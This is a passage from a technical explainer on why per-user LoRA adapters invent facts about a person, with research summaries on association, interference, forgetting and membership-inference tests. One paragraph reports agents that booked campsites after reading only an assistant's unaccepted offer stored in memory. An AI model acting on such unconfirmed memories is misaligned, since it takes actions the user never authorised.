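An adapter could get more missing facts right simply by saying no more often, just as Clara's habit of answering "Ingrid" raised her score on Ingrid's remarks. We can check for this by comparing how often the model says yes to each kind of question:

| Passes over each conversation | Yes, when the topic had come up | Yes, when it had not | Difference |
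|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| 10 | 71% | 8% | 63 points |
| 15 | 91% | 48% | 43 points |

After ten passes, the model had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. But five more passes made it say yes too often again, and after twenty it produced only incoherent text. When a larger model wrote the questions and answers for both training and testing, accuracy fell to 55%, barely better than guessing. Ingrid's adapter would also need to say no to questions that nobody thought of during training, which is harder than rejecting topics close to known ones.

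Deng also looked for the part of the adapter responsible for the wrong answers. In a new set of adapters, the largest changes were to attention weights in layers 21 to 35 of the model's 36. These weights help determine which earlier words the model draws on. When Deng removed the adapters' changes to these weights and tested the model with the instruction to say no, correct denials rose from 40% to 73%, but recall fell from 42% to 22%. Doing the same in layers 5 to 19 changed neither figure by more than 3 percentage points.

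Deng concludes that the same weights support both recall and confabulation. A simpler possibility is that removing the largest changes just weakens the adapter and leaves the base model freer to follow the instruction. Either way, the experiment did not find a separate part of the adapter that produces confabulations and could be removed without losing real facts.

### How much an adapter can hold

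Lack of space probably doesn't explain why the models make things up. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns, so any improvement in prediction had to come from stored information. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable weight. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights has about 40 million trainable weights, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, which is probably enough for three years of one person's messages. Deng's adapters were 361 megabytes each and had only a dozen questions and answers to learn.

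The 10 megabytes are closer to an upper limit than to what ordinary training would store, because the measurements came from long runs designed to store as much as possible. The adapter's location also matters. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the attention layers, like Deng's, stored about a third less than adapters with the same number of weights on the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. On a larger model, the MLP adapters stored more than four times as much as the attention adapters.

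Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied how exact recall depends on the adapter's rank and the amount of text. They trained adapters on two models with 8 billion weights, using long passages and lists of phone numbers, and found that this formula fitted the results closely:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here ΔL is how much training lowers the average loss per token, r is the rank, and ℓ is the number of tokens to memorize. C, α, β and b are constants fitted to the model and data, and the first three are positive. Training therefore lowers the loss more when the rank is higher and less when there is more text. Keeping the same improvement with twice as much text requires multiplying the rank by 2^(β/α), which is 2 if α and β are equal. The formula covers only partial memorization, because Xu and colleagues excluded runs with a final loss of 0.69 or lower.

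That cut-off comes from a probability of 0.5, where the loss is about 0.69. If the correct next token has a probability above 0.5, no other token can be more probable, so a model that always picks the most probable token will get it right.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee correct recall, though. Suppose Ingrid's landlord has a ten-digit phone number, and each digit is a separate token. The model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 at nine positions but only 0.3 at the fourth, where a wrong digit gets 0.6. The average loss is (9 × 0.01 + 1.20)/10, or about 0.13, far below the threshold, yet the model still outputs a wrong number. The mistake can also cause errors in later digits, because the model predicts each digit from the ones before it. The output could then be three digits from Ingrid's messages followed by seven that the model made up.

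Many chat systems choose each token at random according to the probabilities, rather than always picking the most probable one. Even if each correct digit of a ten-digit number had a probability of 0.9, such a system would produce the whole number only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

The phone-number tests show how much recall varies with rank and with the base model. These are the shares of numbers recalled exactly after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over lists of different lengths:

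| Rank | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 55.5% | 28.0% |
| 64 | 100% | 59.3% |

Recall also depends on how the adapter is trained. Xu and colleagues concentrated training on tokens still below the threshold, and one version of this raised Llama's score at rank 64 from 59.3% to 100%. Each adapter in these tests changed only one layer of the model, so an adapter spread over all the layers should be able to store more. The lists were also long, containing hundreds or thousands of numbers.

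Phone numbers are a hard test of recall because a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A person's move to Lyon may come up in dozens of messages, in different words, and the model can state it correctly without reproducing any of them. But exact recall doesn't guarantee that the model can use a fact. *User as Engram* (2026) found that per-user adapters recalled their training facts almost perfectly but did poorly on indirect questions about them.

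### When the model's own guesses enter the data

Real chat histories contain the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. Suppose Ingrid asks for weekend ideas, and the model suggests a lake near Lyon that "your two children would love". She ignores the remark and asks about trains. If a developer later trains the adapter on this chat, the claim about the children will be in the training data and so become a told fact, even though it came from the model and Ingrid never confirmed it. A test that correctly detects what was in the data would flag the claim about the children just as it flags Lyon.

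The usual way of training chat models makes this worse. Developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's replies, as Deng did, which works well if those replies are carefully written. With a log of real chats, this method would train the model directly on its own guesses and use Ingrid's messages only as context. Computing the loss only on her messages would mostly avoid the problem, as it would with Tomas's remarks.

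Magister and colleagues' method could have the same problem. In each conversation, a model replied to a person's question, and the same model then turned both the question and the reply into training questions and answers. An error in the reply could therefore become a correct answer in the training data. They did not measure how often this happened.

There appear to be no published measurements of this effect in models trained on a user's chats. One stray remark among thousands of messages might barely change the weights. The guesses a model makes most often are a bigger worry, because they will appear in many chats and each round of training could make them more probable.

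There is evidence that assistants' guesses turn into facts about the user in systems that keep memories as text outside the model. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors. The user did not respond to the suggestion and asked when their passport would expire, but the memory system saved the suggestion as the user's preference. In another case, an assistant offered to book campsites automatically, and the user never agreed. When the researchers put only that offer into memory, all three agents they tested went ahead with the booking.

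Errors can also enter when the system writes the memory. *MemGuard* (2026) separates memories with no basis in the conversation from inferences that go far beyond it, such as storing "User has anxiety disorder" after a loosely related remark. *KEEPER* (2026) describes false claims that persist as a model repeatedly rewrites its own notes, with each version inheriting the error from the one before.

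These cases show that the problem is real but not how common it would be in an adapter. They involve memories that a user could open and correct, unlike an adapter's weights. The assistant's guesses could also reach the weights in systems such as *DPPM* (2026), in which a second network generates an adapter from the user's history.

### When personal history distorts answers about the world

A model can also make the opposite error, where facts about the user distort its answers about the world. For example, it might wrongly name Lyon as a French writer's birthplace because Ingrid mentions Lyon so often. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied this error in models with the user's history, or a summary of it, in their prompts. They did not train the histories into the weights, so their results are not direct evidence about adapters.

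PFQABench is a test built from the chat histories of 500 users. It has 500 questions about the users and 500 general knowledge questions. The general questions resemble topics in each user's chats, but the chats do not contain the answers. This makes the test deliberately hard, so errors would presumably be rarer in everyday use.

Across three models and four ways of adding the history, accuracy on the general questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. The models could apparently have answered many more without the history. When Sun and colleagues used a probe to detect interference from the history and then removed the history's effect on the model's internal activations, accuracy on the general questions rose to about 80% in most cases. The intervention lowered accuracy on questions about the user by up to 10 points.

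The prompts probably caused some of the errors, because they told the model to answer from the chat history or summary even when the question had nothing to do with the user. A model that followed this instruction would look for a birthplace in Ingrid's chats and find Lyon.

Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learning, using small language models as students and larger ones as teachers. Students whose teachers had read a user's history gave fewer correct answers afterwards, with an average drop of 10.5%. But the instructions differed here too, as the ordinary teachers had to explain the answer in detailed steps, while the personalized ones had to answer concisely from the chat history. Some of the drop may therefore come from shorter explanations.

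## How fine-tuning produces facts that were never in the data

Deng's adapters almost never answered that a subject had not come up, but this does not explain where a particular wrong answer comes from. If a model wrongly answers that Ingrid has used a certain programming language, something made that language more probable than the others. The cause may be association, in which the model learns that two kinds of fact go together, so training it on one fact leads it to produce another that was not in the data. It may also be interference, in which new facts disturb older ones stored in the same weights. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer confidently when it has stored nothing relevant.

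### Facts that bring other facts with them

In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts learned in training to reach conclusions that appear neither in the training text nor in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment with fictional chatbots. The training text described a chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German, and the model then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. In a later experiment, the training text gave only the distances and directions between a codenamed city and other cities, and the model could then name the codenamed city.

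Ingrid's model needs this ability to get from "I moved to Lyon" to "Ingrid speaks French". Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested whether the same ability also produces conclusions with no basis. They wrote each piece of knowledge as a triple (s, r, a), meaning a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Ingrid, lives in, Lyon). A rule then links two triples:

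(s, r₁, b) → (s, r₂, c)

If r₁ is "lives in", b is Paris, r₂ is "speaks" and c is French, the rule is that people who live in Paris speak French. The first triple is the fact and the second is the implication.

The experiment used 100 made-up names in five groups of 20, and each group had its own fact and implication. For the Paris group, the training data stated that all 20 people lived in Paris, but mentioned speaking French for only four of them (20%). After training, the researchers tested whether the model would complete "speaks" with "French" for the other 16 (80%).

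They then repeated the experiment with pairs of unrelated facts. For example, some people lived in Paris and spoke Mandarin, and a man called Daniel Gray was born in Brazil and coded in the programming language Assembly. To illustrate the danger, Huang and colleagues imagine a model that learns that Raul lives in France and concludes that he codes in Java.

To score a model, they sorted the ten possible answers (five facts and five implications) by probability and noted the position of the answer that followed the rule, counting from 0. A model that had learned only that the answer must be a language, and guessed which one, would average 2. These are the averages for the people in the test:

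| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Birth country and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

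All five models nearly always put the real language first. That alone is weak evidence of what the four examples taught them, since the base models presumably already linked Paris with French. The other columns are more informative, because those links could only have come from the fine-tuning data. In 17 of the 20 cases, the average was better than 2, so the models had extended an arbitrary pairing to people for whom it was never stated.

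The figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test result. Even so, Qwen did worse than guessing on two of the pairings. The effect also appeared with real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 real people, paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random, and stated both facts for half of them. For the other half, the average positions ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the sports.

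Four examples per group were enough, and a person's messages could easily contain that many. Suppose that four of Ingrid's friends live in Lyon and each mentions having a cat. Because Ingrid also lives in Lyon, the model could then generate a statement that she has a cat. Real messages would teach such a link less reliably, though. Huang and colleagues trained for 100 passes on short, uniform sentences with no exceptions to the pairing, but Ingrid probably also knows someone in Lyon without a cat.

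### Why the arithmetic treats French and Java alike

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues analyzed a transformer with a single attention layer and nothing else. Its value matrix, W_V, determines what information the layer takes from each earlier token, and its output matrix, W_O, turns that information into scores for the next token. The product of the two, W = W_O W_Vᵀ, works like a table with a row for each possible answer and a column for each person and relation. If the attention weights are fixed, the score of answer a is the sum of two entries:

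score(a | s, r) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

The column for "speaks" can raise the scores of all languages, but only the person's own column can favor one of them. The training data never mention a language for the people in the test, so many different values for the language entries in their columns fit the data equally well. The values that training produces depend on which kind of solution it tends toward.

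If W is trained as a single matrix, training tends toward the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Unnecessary nonzero entries increase this norm, so the unused language entries stay at zero and all the languages tie. Real transformers train the output and value matrices separately, which favors a W with a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one of the separate patterns that make up the matrix. A matrix with one repeated pattern often has a smaller nuclear norm than one with several different patterns.

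A table for two people shows the difference. The data state that Clara lives in Lyon and speaks French, and that Ingrid lives in Lyon. Only x is open:

| | Clara | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. The nuclear norm is √((x − 1)² + 4) for x up to 1 and grows beyond that, so it falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. Training that favors a small nuclear norm therefore fills in a 1. Ingrid's column becomes a copy of Clara's, and the model outputs that Ingrid speaks French. The calculation is the same if the second row is "Java" instead of "French".

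This table is a simplification, because training actually constrains the differences between scores and not the scores themselves. Huang and colleagues proved a result about the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of any other answer. In the solution that training tends toward, the margin is at least 1 for everything in the training data. For the missing implications, it is at least

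min{√(m_train / m_test), 1}

where m_train is the number of people in a group with both facts in the data and m_test is the number with only the first. With 4 and 16 people, the margin is at least 0.5. Even with 1 and 19 it is at least 0.23, which is still enough to put the associated answer first. With a single combined matrix, the margin over other answers of the same kind is exactly 0. The researchers also trained both versions on 20 groups of four people, with both facts stated for only one person per group. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices filled in the missing implications.

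The proof covers one layer with fixed attention, but large models have dozens of layers. It doesn't cover adapters either. However, a LoRA adapter is also a product of two separately trained matrices, B and A, so it may well have a similar bias toward repeated patterns.

An inferred fact and an invented one can therefore come from the same mechanism. "Ingrid speaks French" is a reasonable inference and "Ingrid codes in Java" is not, but that difference depends on facts about the world that the arithmetic doesn't include. This would also help explain why Deng could not remove an adapter's confabulations without losing real facts.

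### Shifts in a general direction

Associations can also be much broader than a link between two facts. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on Gemma 3 12B using tasks from earlier research. In one task, the model always had to choose the safer of two options, though neither option was labeled as safe. Afterwards it could identify itself as cautious.

The adapter pushed the model's activations in almost exactly the same direction at all 40 tokens examined, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Its effect therefore barely depended on the text. The words closest to that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", and also "clarinet". Training a single fixed vector instead of an adapter worked about as well.

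This explains traits better than it explains individual facts. In the hidden-cities task, the researchers added the vector only at the city's codename, and the directions they found had no readable meaning. Adapters on all the model's layers also mostly failed that task. But a trait alone could lead a model to invent facts. If Ingrid's messages are full of careful travel plans, an adapter could push everything the model says about her toward caution, and the model might then claim that she has never been skydiving.

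Such shifts are hard to predict from the data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two adapters on the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One learned 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other learned 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and wrote nine political questions in advance to test this, each answered with a rating from 0 to 9.

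The political answers changed, but not as expected. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the two new models spread theirs more widely. Both new models often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original model gave 5. Both also became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and abortion, a liberal one. They answered most questions similarly, and neither had a clear political leaning.

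The two models moved together, which suggests a cause common to both datasets. If training on the teams had also taught each model its region's politics, the models should have moved apart. Terry points out that both datasets consist of short, opinionated answers, while the original model usually denies having opinions. The training may also have damaged the models. When asked to explain a 9 out of 9 for abortion, the coastal model produced "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A third adapter trained on something like favorite colors could have helped distinguish these explanations from an effect of sports.

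The study is therefore weak evidence for association, but it shows that about a hundred harmless answers can change what a model outputs on an unrelated subject. A model trained on Ingrid's football chats might attribute political views to her that neither she nor a developer could have predicted from those chats.

### Forgetting what the base model could answer

Research on interference began with a suspicion that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes models hallucinate. As Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas recount in *MoRFI* (2026), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-M on question sets with different shares of new facts. The model made more errors when the share was larger. To decide which facts were new, the researchers asked the original model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt. A fact was "highly known"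 if the model always answered correctly and "unknown" if it never did.

Much of this research uses "hallucination" to mean something other than inventing facts about a person. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. By this definition, Ingrid's model hallucinates if it used to place Milan in Italy and now places it in Greece. The definition doesn't cover the two children the model invented for her, because the base model never had a correct answer about them to lose.

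Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikipedia. They tested it on other known facts left out of the training data. Accuracy on these reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Without the unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In two larger models, learning the new facts lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points. The drop was larger, at 18 to 21 points, for facts that a model had answered correctly only some of the time.

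The researchers considered three explanations: fine-tuning might teach a general habit of answering without knowledge, the model might run out of capacity, or new facts might overwrite similar old ones. To distinguish between them, they taught the model which countries a set of fictional places belonged to. Some places had realistic names such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely. With a million fictional places, its score on real places fell by 39 points after training on realistic names, but by at most 4 after training on random identifiers. This supports the overwriting explanation, because a general habit or a lack of capacity should have done similar damage either way.

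In a follow-up with 10,000 places, they replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with random characters. Similarity here is the average cosine similarity to the model's internal representations of real cities, measured before fine-tuning:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
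| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links each subject's representation, its key k, to an answer's direction u. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, one training step changes the score of any answer y for Milan by

η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

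where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The first bracket is large for Greece, so its score rises. The second decides how much of that rise reaches Milan. If the two places have similar keys, "Greece" gains on "Italy" as the answer for Milan, although no training sentence mentions Milan.

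The effects of many new facts on old answers point in different directions and partly cancel out. On this account, the remaining disturbance grows roughly with the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many would disturb old answers about ten times as much. The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead over other answers. The theory predicts which names should do more damage, but not how much. The similarity scores in the table differ by less than a factor of two, while the losses differ by a factor of five.

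The formula should apply to any two facts in the same weights, including two private ones, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test private facts. Suppose Ingrid's friends Clara and Tomas have similar representations, and a later update trains the model on the fact that Clara lives in Grenoble. The model might then output that Tomas lives there too, an invented fact produced by interference.

### Keeping the old answers, or getting them back

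Self-distillation prevents most of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained on all the facts with a second term in the loss:

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

The first term is the usual training loss. The second measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the weight of this second term. With λ = 1, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary training. In a more realistic test on 15,000 examples of general instructions, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

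Using an adapter helped much less than self-distillation. The best LoRA adapter left accuracy on old facts at 83%, compared with 78% for ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for self-distillation. However, a developer can switch an adapter off for questions unrelated to the user, which brings back the old answers.

Neither remedy would obviously stop a model from inventing children. Self-distillation keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, and Deng's base model rarely denied missing facts even before training. Distilling from a frozen copy of that model would help preserve this behavior.

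Some of the forgotten facts may still be in the weights. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven data mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% unknown facts. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, whether or not the original model knew the right one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.3% after training on known facts and 17.8% after training on unknown ones.

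They then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method, MoRFI, selects features that become steadily stronger or weaker as the share of unknown facts rises. They adjusted one such feature at a time in the middle of the model while it answered questions. The best adjustment raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. Adjusting features that had not changed during fine-tuning mostly had no effect or lowered accuracy.

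Across the three models, adjusting the best single feature recovered between about a fifth and two-fifths of the lost accuracy. For the top features, 72–87% of the newly correct answers were also correct in the model trained on known facts. Fine-tuning therefore probably made some facts harder to reach without erasing them. Dimakopoulos and colleagues say that their results do not establish the mechanism of forgetting, and the best adjustments pushed the features well past their original levels instead of restoring them. The method also recovers world knowledge the model already had, and a model that invents a fact about Ingrid has no comparable knowledge to recover.

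### Confident answers with nothing behind them

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a form of hallucination much closer to Ingrid's case. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city, and tested them on people who had never appeared in training.

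A model's best answer about a stranger gives each value a probability equal to how common it is. If there are 100 equally common birthplaces, each should get 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that puts 60% on one city and spreads the rest evenly will nearly always be wrong, and its average loss will be about 5.5.

Early in training, the models learned only these general frequencies. Their performance then stayed level until they began to learn facts about individuals, which was also when they began to give confident wrong answers about strangers. In learning that one person was born in Shanghai, the models apparently also learned to give a specific answer for everyone else. They were less confident about strangers than about people from the training data, which suggests that a model's confidence contains some information about which people it has seen.

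The result probably also applies to people whom Ingrid mentions only in passing. A model that has learned where Tomas and Clara grew up might confidently name a hometown for a colleague who appears in one message. It is less clear whether the result applies to missing facts about Ingrid herself, because her name appears throughout the data. The confidence that comes with a familiar name could make those errors worse, but the experiment did not test missing facts about familiar people.

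When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the new data helped only partly. A developer who updates Ingrid's adapter each month using only that month's messages could therefore damage what the adapter had learned about her older friends. The models had only 44 million weights, not counting token embeddings, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in a large model.

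Part of the problem is that when the training answers contain facts the base model doesn't have, training may teach the model to produce something plausible whenever it lacks a fact. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B using general questions and answers written by volunteers. They split the answers into individual claims and asked the base model several questions about each one to see whether it could recall the claim consistently.

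They then made three training sets that differed in the share of known claims among those that required factual knowledge. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Afterwards they asked the models for biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported by evidence, when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
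| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three training sets taught the model to refuse equally often, but training on answers with unknown claims almost eliminated refusals in the test. The first model was mainly more cautious, and its answers contained fewer correct claims in total (2,679) than those of the other two (4,268 and 3,680). The training answers in the first set were also longer, with more claims per answer.

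Becker and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues may both be right, because they measured different problems. Kaplan and colleagues' results with random identifiers counted against a general habit of answering without knowledge, but they measured the loss of known facts, which interference could cause. Becker and colleagues measured what a model does when it may never have learned the facts, and a learned habit could explain that behavior.

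Becker and colleagues address this by removing unknown claims from the training answers. That can't work for a personalized model, because almost everything in Ingrid's messages is unknown to the base model, and removing it would leave nothing personal to learn. Magister and colleagues added questions whose answer is "no", which targets the same habit without deleting her facts.

### When everything in the data is new

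The proportion of new facts matters most within each kind of fact, which is a problem for personal data. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) created 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, death year, major and university. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 2,000 of them, so that those facts counted as known. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the known people and tested it on the other half.

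Replacing all the training facts of one kind, such as majors, with facts about unknown people cut accuracy on known people's majors by more than half. Accuracy on the other kinds of fact and on real facts from Wikipedia also fell. Small numbers of new facts did much less harm if the data still contained known facts of the same kind. Without those known facts, even a few new ones caused severe errors.

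Nearly every statement in Ingrid's messages about where someone lives or works concerns a private person, so whole kinds of fact are new to the model. A developer could add some public facts of the same kinds. Dang and colleagues added known facts, equal to 20% of the total, to data made up entirely of unknown facts. When the known facts came at the end of training, accuracy on known facts was almost as high as after training only on known facts. Mixing them in throughout worked less well. As in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the errors concerned facts that the model had previously learned, so adding public facts may protect world knowledge without making the model better at recognizing gaps in its knowledge of Ingrid's life.

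Dang and colleagues think that training on new facts weakens the model's attention to the name in a question, so it relies too much on the surrounding words. That could explain why a model trained on Ingrid's life gives Lyon as the birthplace of a French writer. The evidence for this is mixed. Attention to names did fall as errors increased, and limiting how far the attention layers' outputs could change reduced errors. But on the Wikipedia questions, this limit improved accuracy even though attention to names fell further. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention changed very little in their small models and attributed the damage to other layers.

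The evidence is clearer that errors spread more through similar wording than through similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning tasks with unknown facts and then tested it on reworded tasks. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. An adapter trained on question-and-answer pairs such as "Where does Ingrid live?" may therefore cause more wrong answers to similar questions about other people than one trained on her original messages, which rarely resemble such questions.

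## Testing whether a statement was in the training data

The same weights can produce both recalled and invented facts, so Ingrid needs a test she can run on a claim the model has already made. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers first used it to measure how much private data a model leaks, and some now propose it as evidence in copyright disputes. Most of these tests need only the probability the model gives each token of the text, though others look for traces in the model's hidden states. They can work well on passages of a hundred tokens or more, but a fact about Ingrid may be only a few tokens long, and the training data may word it differently.

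### From low loss to likelihood ratios

Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss is a sign that a text was in the training data. The simplest membership test, introduced by Samuel Yeom and colleagues in 2018, flags a text if its average loss per token is below a cut-off. But some texts are easy for any model. Lu, Chi and colleagues point out in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) that an easy text from outside the data can have a lower loss than a difficult one from inside. Suppose Ingrid's model has a loss of 1.1 on "Happy birthday, have a great day!", which she never wrote, and 3.8 on "The tram smelled of glue again", which she did. A cut-off between the two would flag only the birthday message.

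Comparing the model with its base model corrects this. If the base model's losses on the two messages are 1.2 and 5.0, fine-tuning lowered them by 0.1 and 1.2, and the tram message stands out. Subtracting the losses is the same as taking the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

L_base − L_tuned = (1/T) · ln [p_tuned(x) / p_base(x)]

Here x is the text and T is its number of tokens. Anything both models predict easily, such as grammar and stock phrases, cancels out. With an adapter, the comparison takes few extra resources because a developer can run the same model with the adapter on and off.

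Comparing a text's loss before and after fine-tuning does not separate memory of that text from general lessons the model learned from the data. Wigbels and colleagues' adapters, for example, also lowered the loss on pages from a person's history that were not in the training data. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this general improvement after fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion weights on 10,000 texts. The loss fell by 0.393 per token on those texts and by 0.331 on similar unseen texts, so about 84% of the improvement did not depend on whether a text was in the training data.

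The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, deals with both problems. The tester trains many extra models, called shadow models, some with the text in their data and some without it. The tester then fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and calculates which curve better explains the loss of the real model:

Λ = ln p(loss | text in the data) − ln p(loss | text not in the data)

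Suppose the shadow models' losses on the tram message average 2.0 for models trained with it and 2.9 for models trained without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the real model's loss is 2.2, Λ is 2.5, meaning this loss is about 12 times as probable if the message was in the training data as if it wasn't.

The method can require hundreds of shadow models, each trained on data similar to Ingrid's. A developer who has her data could search it for the statement instead. For everyone else, the practical substitute is to compare the personalized model with the base model.

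### Scoring the tokens the model gets wrong

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) improved on this comparison with a test called EZ-MIA, which uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is wrong. At each position, a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. The increase is 18 times larger when p is 0.1 than when p is 0.95. Training on a text therefore has the largest effect where the model predicts it badly, and some of this effect remains even if the correct token never becomes the most probable one.

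For each wrongly predicted position t, the test calculates how far fine-tuning shifted the log-probability of the correct token:

δ_t = ln p_tuned(x_t) − ln p_base(x_t)

P is the sum of the upward shifts, N is the sum of the sizes of the downward shifts, and the score is

EZ = P / N

Suppose the model wrongly predicts three tokens of a message, and the shifts are +1.2, +0.5 and −0.2. Then P is 1.7, N is 0.2 and the score is 8.5, which suggests that the message was in the data. For another message the shifts are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, so the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Doubling every shift would leave both scores the same, so a text does not score higher just because its shifts are larger overall.

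The choice of positions seems to matter more than the exact formula. In one comparison, the test had an AUC of 0.895 at wrongly predicted positions and 0.797 at correctly predicted ones. Using the share of upward shifts instead of P/N did slightly better, at 0.904. Using a different method, Chen and colleagues similarly found that training texts differed most clearly from other texts at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. Such tokens occurred in both kinds of text, but the deterioration was smaller in the training texts, which corresponds to a smaller N in EZ-MIA.

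Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA on GPT-2, a small older model, which had been trained three times on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, EZ-MIA flagged 66.3% of the training passages, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. It needs only one run of each model per text.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

That result comes from full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Ilić and colleagues also trained three models both ways on XSum, a collection of news articles. These are the shares of training passages that EZ-MIA flagged with a false-positive rate of 1%:

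| Model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Guessing would flag 1%, so the test was almost useless on GPT-2 with an adapter. The gap is smaller in larger models but still large.

Some of the gap may come from the training settings. Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter setup, with rank 16, and used the same learning rate for both methods. Adapters usually need a higher rate, so they may have learned less.

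The results also depend on the text. With the same adapter settings, the test flagged 46.7% of passages from a different news collection on Llama-2-7B. On emails from the energy company Enron, the dataset most similar to personal messages, it flagged only 1.8% to 3.4% across three other models with adapters. The AUCs on these emails were between 0.72 and 0.89, so training emails usually scored higher than others, but some of the highest scores must have belonged to emails that were not in the training data, possibly because people quote and forward emails, which leaves near-copies of some absent emails in the data.

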